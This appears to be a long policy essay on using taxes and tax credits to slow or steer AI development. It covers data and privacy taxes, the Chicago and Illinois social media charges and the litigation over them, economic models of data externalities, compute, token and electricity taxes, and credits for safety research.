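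Anthropic's figures weaken the argument by supporters of such monitoring that AI training needs a few enormous data centres that are hard to hide. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the figures really bad news for agreements that depend on watching large clusters, since trailing developers might soon build dangerous models on smaller, unwatched ones. A reply noted that Anthropic's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more.

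A government could instead collect the tax when a company sells access to the model, wherever the model was trained. That would protect the revenue, but the tax would not apply to a company that kept a powerful model for its own research, which a tax meant to slow AI should also cover.

Sammet and Wale admit that companies with large existing models would gain an advantage, because the government can't tax past training. An incumbent with an untaxed 175-billion-parameter model trained on 45 TB would pay $111 million to add 5 TB, while a newcomer training on the full 50 TB from scratch would pay $1.1 billion. The advantage shrinks as old models go out of date and incumbents have to start again, but it could still decide which companies survive the first few years. Sammet and Wale would use the revenue to offset some of the inequality, for instance through a universal basic income or transfers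 to poorer countries, and they also suggest spending it on safety research, but none of these uses would compensate new competitors for the higher tax.

### Charging for what data reveals

A privacy tax has no need of parameters or terabytes. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Intersectional Data and the Social Cost of Digital Extraction*, proposes to price each piece of data by how much it reveals about a person's protected characteristics, such as race, gender and disability. Someone who opens a fitness app at the same early hour every day, for example, gives away clues about age, gender and health. The price is

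V(X) = c + λ·I(X; S).

X is the piece of data, c is what it costs the company to produce or process, and S is the person's whole combination of protected characteristics. The mutual information I(X; S) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about S on average. The surcharge is λ·I(X; S), where λ (lambda) is the price society puts on each unit of revealed information.

Suppose two characteristics have two possible values each, and all four combinations are equally likely. An observer who knows nothing about a person lacks two bits of information, the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Data that reveals one characteristic supplies one bit. At an invented λ of 10 cents per bit, collecting it from 20 million people would cost a company $2 million. Data that shows only whether the two characteristics match would cost the same, because it rules out two of the four combinations and so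 also supplies one bit. But it reveals nothing about either characteristic alone, so a tax calculated on each one separately would charge nothing for this data. This is why Garrido-Merchán measures the combination.

Pricing items one at a time still fails in some cases. An encrypted record and its key would both go untaxed because neither reveals anything alone, even though together they reveal the full record. A company with two copies of one record would be taxed twice for a single disclosure. A workable tax would have to charge for what each new item adds to the data the company already holds, which means inspecting the whole collection.

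Garrido-Merchán says that λ cannot be calculated, because it expresses how much profiling a society will tolerate. Garrido-Merchán also concedes that dominant companies might absorb the surcharge or pass it on, and that they could manipulate the measurement unless regulators had strong rights to audit them. The proposal is a serious one for data brokers and advertisers. For frontier training, it would tax almost the wrong thing, since a developer could teach a model advanced chemistry from textbooks that reveal nothing about anyone and owe no surcharge.

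### Charging for dependence on other people's data

The third aim, returning value to the public, entered American politics in 2019, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend". In response, the California Data Dividends Working Group (2020), an independent team of scholars and practitioners, proposed a tax on "data dependence". It argued that data becomes valuable mainly when a company combines many people's records, so the state should tax the combined data and spend the money on public goods instead of paying individuals.

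The group recommended tax brackets based on how many Californians' data a company stores. The state would apply them to the company's revenue from California. The group chose revenue over profit because many such companies sacrifice profit for growth. Suppose, using invented rates, that revenue from the first million users is exempt, revenue from the next nine million is taxed at 1%, and revenue from any beyond that is taxed at 2%. A car dealer with a few thousand customers would owe nothing. A company with 20 million Californian users and $2.4 billion of revenue in the state earns $120 per user. It would owe $10.8 million on the middle bracket and $24 million on the top one, which together equal 1.45% of that revenue.

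The working group proposed no rates and admitted that drawing the brackets is "more an art than a science", which leaves room for lobbying. It offered a simpler flat tax on every company that meets a yes-or-no test adapted from California's privacy law, but preferred the brackets because a flat tax could burden smaller and younger companies. It also wanted a separate tax on sales of personal data. It considered but did not recommend a charge on each unit of data, which would have relied on companies' own assessments, or a charge on each use, which would have required counting technology that did not yet exist.

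The number of users is a reasonable basis for taxing a social network, but a poor one for taxing an AI developer that trained its models on the public web and sells to a few hundred large companies. Nicholas Vincent, who worked on the California plan, proposed a replacement in June 2026. Under his proposal, any highly capable, profitable AI system is presumed to owe much of its value to data that the public created. A company can reduce its tax by showing which data produced which capabilities and that it obtained this data fairly, for instance under a licence.

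The taxable amount is

B = s·(1 − e)·R,

where R is the company's yearly profit above a normal return, s is the share that the government presumes to come from public data, and e is the share of the model's useful data that the company has accounted for. In Vincent's example R is $10 billion and s is 50%, so a company that explains nothing is taxed on $5 billion. If it accounts for half of the data, the base falls to $2.5 billion. Vincent leaves the rate open. At 20%, each additional percentage point of explained data would save the company $10 million, which is a strong reason to keep good records.

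The company would first list its datasets, state how it acquired each one, and prove it with contracts or similar documents. It would then show how much of each dataset went into training, and at which stage. Finally, it would run ablations, experiments that train a model without one dataset to see which abilities suffer. Independent auditors would check this evidence under rules set by the tax authorities, and more capable models would require more of it. Synthetic data would carry the same obligations as the data behind it, so a company couldn't avoid them by having a model rewrite web text.

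The last step is the weakest. Suppose a developer trains on Wikipedia and on a licensed encyclopedia that covers the same subjects. Removing either one changes the model very little, because the model can learn much the same material from the other. The developer could credit the licensed encyclopedia for the model's knowledge, and an auditor would struggle to prove otherwise. Removing both would show their combined effect, but not how to divide the credit. Full-sized ablations of a frontier model would also be extremely expensive, so companies would run them on small models and hope that the results held for large ones. Vincent accepts that attribution will always be imperfect and suggests starting with broad grades of evidence instead of exact scores.

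Vincent's tax would do little to slow a dangerous project, because a developer that licensed and documented all its data would owe almost nothing, no matter how powerful its model became. The tax's value for safety is in the records it would produce. An auditor checking whether a model was trained on material about biological weapons would have a list of datasets to examine, with evidence of how the developer used each one.

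## Taxes on data collection in practice: laws, revenue and economic models

As far as is publicly known, no government has enacted a data tax to make AI safer. The closest tests are new charges on social media companies, based on how many local people each company collects data about. Chicago has charged companies since January 2026, and Illinois will start in January 2027. Both charges resemble the brackets the California working group proposed, but they are based on the number of people rather than revenue.

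### Charges per person

| Measure | People counted each month | Monthly rate per person | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, Social Media Amusement Tax | Residents, above the first 100,000, whose data a social media business collects | 50 cents | In force since January 1, 2026; under challenge in court |
| Illinois, Social Media Platform Fee | Illinois users from whom a platform collects data | 10, 25 or 50 cents, rising with the number of users | Signed June 16, 2026; starts January 1, 2027; under challenge in court |
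| Minnesota, 2025 bills | Minnesota users whose data a social media business collects | The same tiers as Illinois | Not enacted |
| New York, bills since 2021 | Consumers, above the first million, whose data any for-profit company collects | 5 to 50 cents, rising with the number of consumers | Not enacted, despite repeated introduction |

Chicago's city council passed its tax by 30 votes to 18 in December 2025, according to NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2026). NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok, is suing to overturn the tax. Companies file monthly returns and count each resident once a month, according to EY's *Chicago's new social media amusement tax is effective January 1, 2026* (2026). Holding only a person's contact details doesn't trigger the tax.

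Illinois's monthly fee on social media platforms has three tiers, according to EY's *Illinois budget includes new social media and digital taxes* (2026). Platforms with 100,000 to 500,000 users in the state pay 10 cents per user, those with 500,000 to 1 million pay $40,000 plus 25 cents for each user above 500,000, and larger platforms pay $165,000 plus 50 cents for each user above 1 million. EisnerAmper's *Illinois Enacts Statewide Social Media Platform Fee* (2026) adds that the 10 cents applies only to users above the first 100,000. This is consistent with the second tier's $40,000 base, which equals 10 cents for each of 400,000 users.

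A platform with 2 million users in Illinois will therefore owe

$165,000 + $0.50 × 1,000,000 = $665,000 a month,

or about $8 million a year. Minnesota's bills would have produced the same charge. Chicago would charge a platform with 2 million users in the city $950,000 a month, because it exempts only the first 100,000. A platform above the top thresholds of both the city and the state will owe a dollar a month for each additional Chicagoan, half to each government.

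New York's schedule starts higher and rises more slowly. A company with 2 million consumers in the state would owe $50,000 a month, and one with 5 million would owe $500,000. The full rate of 50 cents each would apply only to consumers beyond the first 10 million.

### Do the charges reach AI chatbots?

The Illinois fee probably doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot. According to the text quoted in Walczak's *Illinois’ New Social Media Tax Is a Shambles*, the law covers services whose main purpose is to let people interact with what other users have posted. Chatbot users read text from a model instead. An app on which people post AI-made videos for one another would be much closer to the definition.

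Chicago's wording is harder to apply to chatbots. The ordinance, as NetChoice quotes it, defines social media as services that let people view, share and engage with images, video and audio in formats that include "artificial intelligence". A chatbot that makes pictures could arguably fit that definition. But according to EY, the ordinance also excludes cloud software, internet search, and websites whose content doesn't come from users, even if they offer interactive features. A paid chatbot probably falls under one of those exclusions. In February 2026 the city was still preparing guidance.

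Only New York's bills would clearly apply to chatbots, because they cover any large company that collects consumer data for its business. The developer of a chatbot with 5 million users in the state would owe $6 million a year. That is little compared with what a frontier developer spends on computing, and the amount would not depend on how cautious the developer is.

Some frontier developers will pay the Illinois fee anyway because they also own social networks, as Google does with YouTube and Meta does with Facebook and Instagram. But their bills will depend on how many people in Illinois watch videos or read posts, and will not increase if they train a larger model on data they already hold.

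### A headcount doesn't reward collecting less

The platform with 2 million Illinois users would still owe $665,000 a month if it stopped recording their locations, contacts and browsing histories and kept only what they post. It would owe the same if it doubled what it recorded. It can reduce the fee only by reducing the number of users from whom it collects any data. Garrido-Merchán's privacy tax, by contrast, would fall if the platform's data revealed less.

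The charges could increase data collection. Chicago presumes that a user with an address or internet connection in the city is a resident unless the company proves otherwise. The company saves 50 cents a month for each user it proves is not a resident, so it has a reason to collect better information about where people live. In a letter asking Governor JB Pritzker to veto the Illinois fee, NetChoice (2026) similarly predicted that platforms would have to track and verify home addresses. NetChoice's members have an interest in defeating the fee, but Walczak, a fellow at the Tax Foundation, also expects more identity checks and location tracking, along with more paywalls and limits on multiple accounts.

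A separate tax in the same Illinois law gives companies a better incentive by rewarding them for using less personal data. From January 2027, companies that earn more than $1 million a year in the state from automated advertisements that use viewers' personal information will pay 10% of those receipts. Advertisements chosen without personal information appear not to be taxed. A company selling $100 million of targeted advertising would keep $90 million after tax, so it would gain by switching to untargeted advertisements if they could earn more than that. It could still collect personal data for other purposes, including training AI.

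### Revenue so far

Minnesota officially estimated that its proposed tax would raise $45.5 million in the first fiscal year and $92.7 million in the next. Revenue would roughly double like this if the tax began halfway through the first fiscal year. Illinois expects its platform fee to raise $200 million a year, according to WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026).

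Chicago is the only one of the four with actual receipts. The city first forecast $31 million for 2026 and now expects $48.6 million, nearly 57% more (WTTW News, December 2026). At $6 per person per year, that is an average of 8.1 million taxed users. Chicago has about 2.7 million residents, so the city is collecting for roughly three platforms per resident, not counting each platform's exempt users.

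The higher receipts suggest that platforms have not left the city or shed many users to avoid the tax. Another possible explanation is that the first forecast was too low, since the city had no similar tax to base it on.

Chicago held all of the 2026 revenue in reserve in case it lost in court. Mayor Brandon Johnson's proposed budget for 2027 would spend $66.2 million from the tax and keep $31.2 million in reserve. Most of the spending would go to the health department, partly to reopen a mental health clinic and send counsellors to some emergency calls. If the city collects the $49.2 million it expects in 2027 and then has to refund everything, the reserve will cover only about a third of the refunds. Nicole Lee, a member of the city council, told the administration she was uncomfortable spending money the city may have to return.

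### The case for the charges and the practical objections

Supporters present the charges as payment for harm. Pritzker's office argued that technology companies profit from surveilling young people and from addictive algorithms while the public bears the consequences, according to The Independent's *This state might start charging a social media fee*. Johnson's administration made a similar argument for having platforms help pay for mental health care.

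This is how one would justify a corrective tax, but the charges don't vary with the harm. A platform that removed its most addictive features would owe less only if some users left. The Illinois money also wouldn't necessarily go towards repairing the damage. TaxProf Blog's *More States Proposing Social Media Taxes and Digital Ad Taxes* reports that the governor's original plan directed it to the state's general funds to support schools. The stronger argument for the charges is that they are a simple way to raise money from large companies that provide free services and so escape most sales taxes.

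Opponents doubt that the charges are simple. At a hearing on a similar Nebraska bill, which would tax social media companies for their local users, the Council On State Taxation, which represents multistate businesses, told legislators that the tax would be an administrative and financial burden on the state, TaxProf Blog reports. Business groups at the hearing also predicted long court cases.

The text of the Illinois law supports the administrative objection. Walczak points out that it doesn't define a user. It doesn't settle whether one person with three accounts counts once or three times, or whether a traveller who opens an app during a stop at Chicago's airport counts as an Illinois user. The law raises the fee with inflation from 2028 but rounds "down to the nearest whole number". With 3% inflation, the 50-cent rate would be 51.5 cents before rounding. Rounding the increase down to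 a whole dollar would leave the rate at 50 cents, while rounding the new rate down to a whole dollar would make it zero.

It is also unclear whether the penalty compounds. The state adds 100% of an unpaid fee every month, and possibly 100% of earlier penalties. A platform that missed one payment of $665,000 and settled six months later would owe about $4.7 million if the penalty does not compound and $42.6 million if it does. State officials could resolve some of these questions through regulations, but they have little time before the first reports are due.

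Illinois also forbids platforms from charging local users more to recover the fee. Kilpatrick's *Illinois Tax Grab Update* notes that a court recently struck down a comparable ban in Maryland's tax on digital advertising. Without the ban, users or local advertisers might pay some of the fee, though even with it a platform could spread the cost across customers nationwide.

### The lawsuits

NetChoice sued Chicago in March 2026. On September 11, 2026, it sued Illinois, filing separate complaints against the platform fee and the advertising tax. All three cases are in the Cook County Circuit Court.

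NetChoice's main argument is based on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that bars states and cities from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is discriminatory if the government does not also collect it on similar goods or services sold by other means. Chicago's tax applies only to online companies. NetChoice relies on a 2013 decision in which the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a tax rule for online advertising because no equivalent rule applied to offline advertising. It also cites a congressional report stating that services with no offline counterpart should be exempt from tax.

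As Kilpatrick understands it, Illinois chose the word "fee" partly to avoid this problem. The federal law doesn't count a charge as a tax if it pays for a specific privilege, service or benefit. But the state gives platforms no obvious service in return, and money that supports schools looks like general revenue. The label probably won't help much unless the state can connect the charge to something the platforms receive.

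NetChoice also argues that the charges violate the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press and in practice fell on a few large newspapers. The social media charges likewise apply to one kind of publisher and exempt smaller ones. Techdirt's *Illinois’ Social Media Tax Is A Modern Stamp Act* (2026) argues that Pritzker strengthened the case against the fee by describing it as a way to protect children and make large technology companies pay, because this suggests an intent to punish particular publishers. Chicago and Illinois would have a weak case if they replied that they are taxing data collection and not speech, because neither taxes shops or other websites that collect the same data.

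The Constitution also limits taxes that burden trade between states. NetChoice gives the example of a student with a permanent home in New York who attends university in Chicago. If both places had the same tax, each could count the student as a resident and tax the same account. *Illinois sued over digital tax, fee* (Talamonti, 2026) reports that the overlap between Chicago and Illinois has led to another complaint about double taxation.

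Under the Illinois constitution, Chicago needs the legislature's permission to tax an occupation, and NetChoice argues that running a social network is an occupation. This claim applies only to the city, because the state has broader powers to tax, as NetChoice concedes.

Chicago's lawyers say they are confident of winning and plan to argue in December for dismissal before trial. WTTW News reports that the next hearing is on December 8 and that an appeal is almost certain if the city succeeds. *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan* (Stapleton, 2026) described the governor as confident about the Illinois fee in June. Pritzker's office did not immediately comment on the September lawsuits, and news coverage through early December mentions no detailed answer from the state and no ruling. Travis Weaver, a Republican legislator, had filed a bill in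 August to repeal the fee.

As in these cases, a future state tax on online chatbots alone would be subject to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, and a developer might argue that a model's answers are protected speech. A broader tax on every company that collects data, such as New York's, would be easier to defend against the charge that it singles out publishers. The Act doesn't restrict Congress, so it wouldn't be an obstacle to a national data tax.

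### When one person's data reveals another's

Economists have a stronger argument for taxing data than the one politicians usually make. Data about one person often reveals something about other people, who have no say in the sale. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2022) models a platform that offers to buy data from users who value their privacy and whose characteristics are correlated.

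In a version with two neighbours and invented figures, the neighbours' private characteristics have a correlation of 0.9. If one neighbour sells their data, the platform's uncertainty falls by half about that person and by 40.5% about the other. If both sell, it falls by 62.7% about each.

Each neighbour would need $100 to accept the platform knowing everything about them, and a proportionate amount for less. Selling alone would reveal half of this information, so a lone seller would ask for $50. But someone who expects the neighbour to sell expects the platform to learn 40.5% anyway. Selling too would reveal only another 22.2 percentage points, so $22.20 is enough.

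Suppose complete knowledge of each neighbour is worth $50 to the platform. It gains $62.70 by buying both neighbours' data and pays them $44.40. The neighbours lose privacy worth $125.40, twice what the platform gains, even though each finds it worthwhile to sell. A tax of more than $9.15 per person would make the purchase unprofitable and leave society $62.70 better off.

Acemoglu and co-authors find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. They propose a mediator that transforms data before a platform receives it, so that one person's data reveals less about others. This would be more precise than a tax, but people would have to trust the mediator.

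Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Tan Gan (2022) study a similar externality in *The Economics of Social Data*, but are less critical of data collection. In their model, an intermediary buys consumers' data and sells it to a firm, which uses it to adjust its products and prices. Each consumer's data helps predict the behaviour of the others, so the intermediary can pay each one less. When there are very many consumers, the intermediary captures the whole value of the information.

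Yet the data can also create value, because firms can use it to offer people products that suit them better. The intermediary removes names from the data when this increases the total gain to firms and consumers. A tax that ended the trade could therefore destroy that value. A tax on the intermediary's profit would share the gains more widely and be less likely to stop worthwhile trades.

### When a tax leads platforms to collect more

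In the example of the neighbours, a person either hands over data or doesn't. Real platforms also choose how much to record about each user, and this changes the effect of a tax. In *Taxation and privacy protection on Internet platforms* (2018), Francis Bloch and Gabrielle Demange model a monopoly platform whose users differ in how much they dislike losing privacy. They find that a tax per user can increase data collection.

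Suppose, for example, that a million people might use a platform. If it records half of what it could, all of them join and it earns $1 a month from each. If it records everything, half of them find this intolerable and stay away, but it earns $2 a month from each of the rest. Both strategies bring in $1 million a month, so the platform has no reason to prefer the more intrusive one.

Suppose a state now charges 50 cents per user, with no exemption. The tax costs $500,000 under the moderate strategy and $250,000 under the intrusive one. The platform therefore earns $250,000 more after tax if it has half as many users and records everything about them. A 10% tax on revenue would cost $100,000 under either strategy, so it would not affect the choice.

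Bloch and Demange find that a government can reduce data collection by taxing revenue from the further exploitation of data more heavily than revenue from its immediate use. Letting people use a service without data collection can also reduce it. The Illinois advertising tax is closer to the first remedy than the platform fee is, though it does not make exactly the same distinction.

Competition would weaken the effect, because users who disliked the intrusion could move to another platform. Large social networks face less of this pressure than most businesses, since people want to be where their friends are.

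### Data taxes and long-run growth

Growth models describe the economy after decades of adjustment. In *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021), Lin William Cong, Danxia Xie and Longtian Zhang treat data as an input to innovation. In their model, consumers sell their data but dislike losing privacy. Innovators combine the data with labour to develop new products, and several can use the same data at once.

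A market economy in this model eventually grows as fast as an ideally managed one, but at a different level of output. Its innovators use too much data and employ too few people. Cong and co-authors recommend subsidising innovators instead of regulating data directly.

In a model of this type, a constant tax on data collection can leave long-run growth unchanged. Suppose the tax makes the supply of data 20% smaller every year than it would be without the tax. Data and the stock of innovations that depends on it then start from a lower level but grow at the same annual rate. Output may be lower and people may have more privacy, but growth returns to its earlier rate. The adjustment could still take many years, so a government that wanted to delay a dangerous AI system for a short time could not rely on the long-run result.

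The models reach different results because they allow people and companies to respond in different ways. In Acemoglu and co-authors' model, users decide whether to sell their data, so a charge per person can stop harmful sales. In Bloch and Demange's model, the platform can make up for having fewer users by collecting more data from each. Bergemann and co-authors give more weight to the benefits that data brings to buyers, and Cong and co-authors look so far ahead that a one-time fall in data collection no longer affects growth. None of the models includes accidents caused by AI. If collecting more data made these accidents worse, the added harm could justify a higher tax.

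Bloch and Demange's model is probably the best guide to the charges that Chicago and Illinois have chosen, because platforms can easily change how much they record about each user. Illinois will require platforms to report their average number of users in the state. These figures will show whether people leave but not how much the platforms collect about those who stay, so they can't confirm whether the model is the best guide.

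## Other taxes and tax credits aimed at safety

The charges in Chicago and Illinois depend on how many people use a platform, which has little to do with how carefully a company develops AI. A government could instead tax something more closely related to AI's dangers, or use the tax system to pay for safety work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares the possible taxes and distinguishes three purposes: correcting harmful behaviour, redistributing AI's costs and gains, and paying for oversight. Only a tax meant for the first purpose has to change what companies do in order to succeed.

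### What a corrective tax should measure

According to Faivre and Cen, the base of a corrective tax must meet three conditions. Officials must be able to verify it from records or reports. It must be the harmful activity itself or the closest measurable substitute. The company must be able to reduce it, because a charge on something the company can't change won't affect its behaviour. They would tax near the point of sale when harm grows with use, and tax development when it causes harm that is hard to reverse.

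Computing power is measurable, since data centres already bill customers for it, and a developer can reduce its use by training smaller models. A tax on purchases of computing would cover both training and everyday use. Large developers could avoid it by building their own data centres, so the tax would have to cover internal use too, probably at a fixed amount per unit because there is no sale price to tax. The link between computing and harm is much weaker. The tax would fall equally on computing for safety tests and computing for new capabilities, and better algorithms would erode it, as they would a data tax.

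A token tax falls on the use of finished models. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe it as a surcharge at the point of sale, so a 10% tax on $1 of tokens would raise 10 cents. They would tax only final consumption and exempt, for example, a chatbot that one business sells to another. Providers already count tokens for billing but could misreport them, so cloud companies would check the counts. If that failed, the cloud company would apply a standard rate based on average use and, as a last resort, inspect the system from the inside. The tax suits harms that grow with use, and Irwin and colleagues designed it for economic harms such as lost wages and tax revenue. Like a data tax collected at the point of sale, it misses models that a developer keeps for its own research.

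Electricity is the easiest of the four to measure, because utilities already meter it. A tax on it fits the harm that data centres do to power grids and local bills, but not the risk of accidents. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets a rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a training run of 10^26 operations would use about 97 million kilowatt-hours. The developer would owe $1.1 million in electricity tax, compared with about $8.5 billion under Sammet and Wale's data tax. The developer could also reduce the electricity tax by buying more efficient chips, without making the model any safer.

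An excess-profit tax applies to profit above a normal return. Faivre and Cen suggest it for the risks of very large models, because it falls on the companies that gain most and needs no size limit for them to slip under. But they concede that it doesn't put a price on any particular harm. In the small model of safety spending, a firm that can deduct both its safety spending and its losses from a profit tax at rate t would minimise

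(1 − t)·(s + b·L·p0·exp(−ks)).

The factor 1 − t doesn't change the best value of s, so the firm spends as much on safety as before. The tax might still slow a race if it took more from the winner than from the losers, because developers would then gain less by finishing first. At present the tax would miss several of the main competitors. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax.

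### Exemptions for safer systems

None of these four taxes falls when a company makes its model safer. Faivre and Cen discuss reducing or waiving the tax for systems that do well on specified benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy. This would give a tax on computing or profit some of the corrective effect it lacks.

A tax discount that grows with each additional point on a safety test would spread the incentive more evenly than an exemption with a single cutoff. Suppose a developer owes $100 million, and the law waives the tax for models that refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests in a standard test. A developer at 94% would spend up to $100 million to gain one more point. A developer at 60% might not try, and one at 96% would save no more tax by improving.

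Companies could also train their models to pass the test without reducing the underlying risk, so officials would have to keep changing it. An exemption based on a safety benchmark could go to the most powerful models, including those that pose the greatest danger if they fail, because safety scores tend to rise with general ability. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites studies that found a heavy correlation between the two.

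Putting any price on some harms may be wrong, and Faivre and Cen give privacy loss and discriminatory decisions as examples. A tax on privacy violations suggests that a company may commit as many as it can afford. It would also trivialise the loss of some victims, who lose far more than any realistic payment. This objection directly challenges Garrido-Merchán's surcharge on revealed information, and it is strongest where a tax would replace a ban. A government could ban the worst uses of personal data and tax the lawful collection that remains, although companies would then lobby to have more practices taxed and fewer banned.

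### Relocation, lobbying and who bears the cost

Like a data tax, taxes on electricity, computing and profit could drive data centres, training or reported profits to places with lower taxes. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned that taxing AI would slow American development and shift it elsewhere. People who want a slower race might welcome the American slowdown, but they would gain little if the same work continued in another country.

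Lobbying could weaken a tax before it takes effect. AI companies have money and technical expertise, while the people who would benefit from the tax are scattered and less organised. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that corporate lobbying is associated with lower effective tax rates. Companies could easily lobby for lenient benchmark exemptions, because few legislators can tell whether a proposed test is demanding.

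A developer may also pass the tax on to its users through higher prices. If harm grows with use, this is part of how the tax works, because people use the product less. But higher prices do little to reduce danger that comes from training. The burden could fall most heavily on poorer users and small companies that build products on other developers' models.

Finally, a rich developer may treat the tax as permission to pay and go ahead, as it could with a data tax. This is most worrying where no payment could reverse the damage. Faivre and Cen still consider carefully targeted taxes worthwhile. Their own test supports this for electricity and water, but much less for catastrophic accidents, because none of the tax bases that officials can measure is closely tied to the harm.

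### A credit for safety research

A government could pay for safety work instead of taxing a proxy for danger. It could do this through a tax credit, which is subtracted from a company's tax bill. The general federal research credit doesn't distinguish between research that makes a model safer and research that makes it more capable. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a 2025 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would add a 25% credit that covers only safety and security research.

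The credit would cover eight areas: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment (making AI systems act according to human values), transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on these areas than it did the year before. It would also have to publish its findings, except details it had to withhold for security, and maintain a public policy for managing risks as its models became more capable. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it. Axios (2025) reported in March that the group was about to press Republicans to include the credit in their budget package, but the law Congress passed in July did not contain it.

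The proposal leaves some doubt about how much a company would receive. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives a $10 million benefit, so the 25% applies to all of that spending, not only to the increase. But Haykel also calls the $10 million "tax-exempt" income. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, exempting that much income would save the company only $2.1 million, while a credit would save it the full $10 million.

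Suppose a firm raises its safety research from $100 million to $140 million and receives a true credit.

| | 25% of the increase | 25% of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | $10 million | $35 million |
| What the extra $40 million of research costs the firm | $30 million | $5 million |
| Public cost per extra dollar of research | 25 cents | 88 cents |

The last row assumes that the firm would have stayed at $100 million without the credit. Under the second version, a firm that spends $100 million receives nothing, but a firm that spends one dollar more receives $25 million. Above that point, each additional dollar earns 25 cents under either version, so under the second the government pays an extra $25 million for research that the firm was already doing.

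A credit on the increase in research spending is cheaper but has a serious flaw, because this year's spending becomes next year's baseline. An extra dollar of research earns 25 cents now and reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. The firm gains only by having the money a year earlier, which is worth about 2.3 cents at an interest rate of 10%. It could also exploit the rule by alternating between $100 million and $140 million a year, earning $10 million every second year, while a competitor that spent a steady $120 million would receive nothing.

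Congress could avoid both problems by fixing the baseline at what each company spent before the law passed, with a separate rule for new companies. In the small model, the firm that bears a tenth of the loss spends $35 million on safety. A 25% credit on anything above that would cost $3.6 million, raise the firm's spending to $49 million, and cut the expected loss to everyone from $500 million to $375 million. If spending more this year instead raised next year's baseline, each extra dollar would earn only 2.3 cents, and the firm would add little more than $1 million.

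An ordinary tax credit also doesn't immediately help a company that owes no tax. Alphabet and Meta could use it but OpenAI and Anthropic could not, which would give the established technology companies an advantage. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays any unused amount in cash, or transferable, so that an unprofitable developer can sell it to a company that owes tax.

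### Relabelling ordinary research

The firm in the example could also reach $140 million without any new research, by reclassifying $40 million of existing projects as safety work. The eight areas are broad enough to make this easy. Training a model to follow instructions more closely is alignment research, but it also makes a better product. Work on a chatbot's interface could count as research on collaboration between people and AI. A company with a $2 billion research budget would need to relabel only 2% of it to collect the $10 million or $35 million.

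Arbel says the most serious objection to such subsidies is that safety work is hard to tell from capability work, but doubts that companies would exploit this. Arbel argues that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would gain them little and could damage their reputations. This is a good reply to the fear that the credit would pay for more capability research, but a weaker one to the fear that companies would relabel capability work as safety work. Relabelling takes only a change in the accounts and lets a company collect money for work it would have done anyway.

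Publishing the research would let outside researchers judge whether a project concerned safety, but they still couldn't tell whether the company would have done it without the credit. The tax authorities would need technical advisers, and an auditor would have to compare the company's project records from before and after the credit began.

Arbel points to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which used a tax credit to encourage research on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases in the following decades. Drug companies already had plenty of money, so the credit worked by changing where they spent additional money, and Arbel expects the same of AI developers. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier version of the proposal, notes that a drug for a rare disease is easier to recognise than safety research, and that a regulator eventually decides whether the drug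 works. That version would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refine them as the field matures, since waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research in the meantime.

### A credit for buyers of certified products

A tax credit for buyers would reward safer products rather than research spending. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, a draft by Arbel (2025) and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal, calls this an "AI Reliability Credit". People and businesses would pay less tax if they bought AI systems that met recognised safety standards, much as they have when buying efficient appliances or electric cars.

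By 2026 Arbel was suggesting a tax credit of perhaps 10% on each token. A business that spent $1 million a year on a certified model would save $100,000, and an uncertified competitor would have to cut its price by 10% to match. Foreign developers would face the same pressure if they wanted American customers. The certificate would also help buyers who can't judge a model's safety, if the tests behind it were sound.

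If certified sales reached $20 billion a year, this credit would cost the government $2 billion a year. It would also make AI cheaper, whereas a token tax would make it more expensive. If the lower price led customers to use 10% more AI, certified products would have to cause at least 9% less harm per use than the products they replaced for total harm to fall.

The draft combined the two credits with escalating penalties for unsafe companies and would have spent the proceeds on public safety research, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025). The penalties included repayment of earlier tax benefits if a company's system later failed badly. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel in the *SMU Law Review*, is almost certainly a revised and retitled version of the draft. It has the same authors and keeps the research credit, the incentive for buyers and the use of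 recovered money for public safety work. Its abstract no longer lists escalating penalties as a separate mechanism, and puts more weight on competition with China and on making safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

### What Congress could pass and what states have enacted

Most contested bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate to end debate, but tax bills can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen count this as an advantage of taxes over other AI rules. The advantage is smaller for the conditions that would make a tax or credit improve safety, because the Senate's Byrd rule lets members have a provision removed if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim. A 25% credit would probably survive such a challenge. A general duty to publish a safety policy probably would not,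 though it would have a better chance if publication were a condition of the credit.

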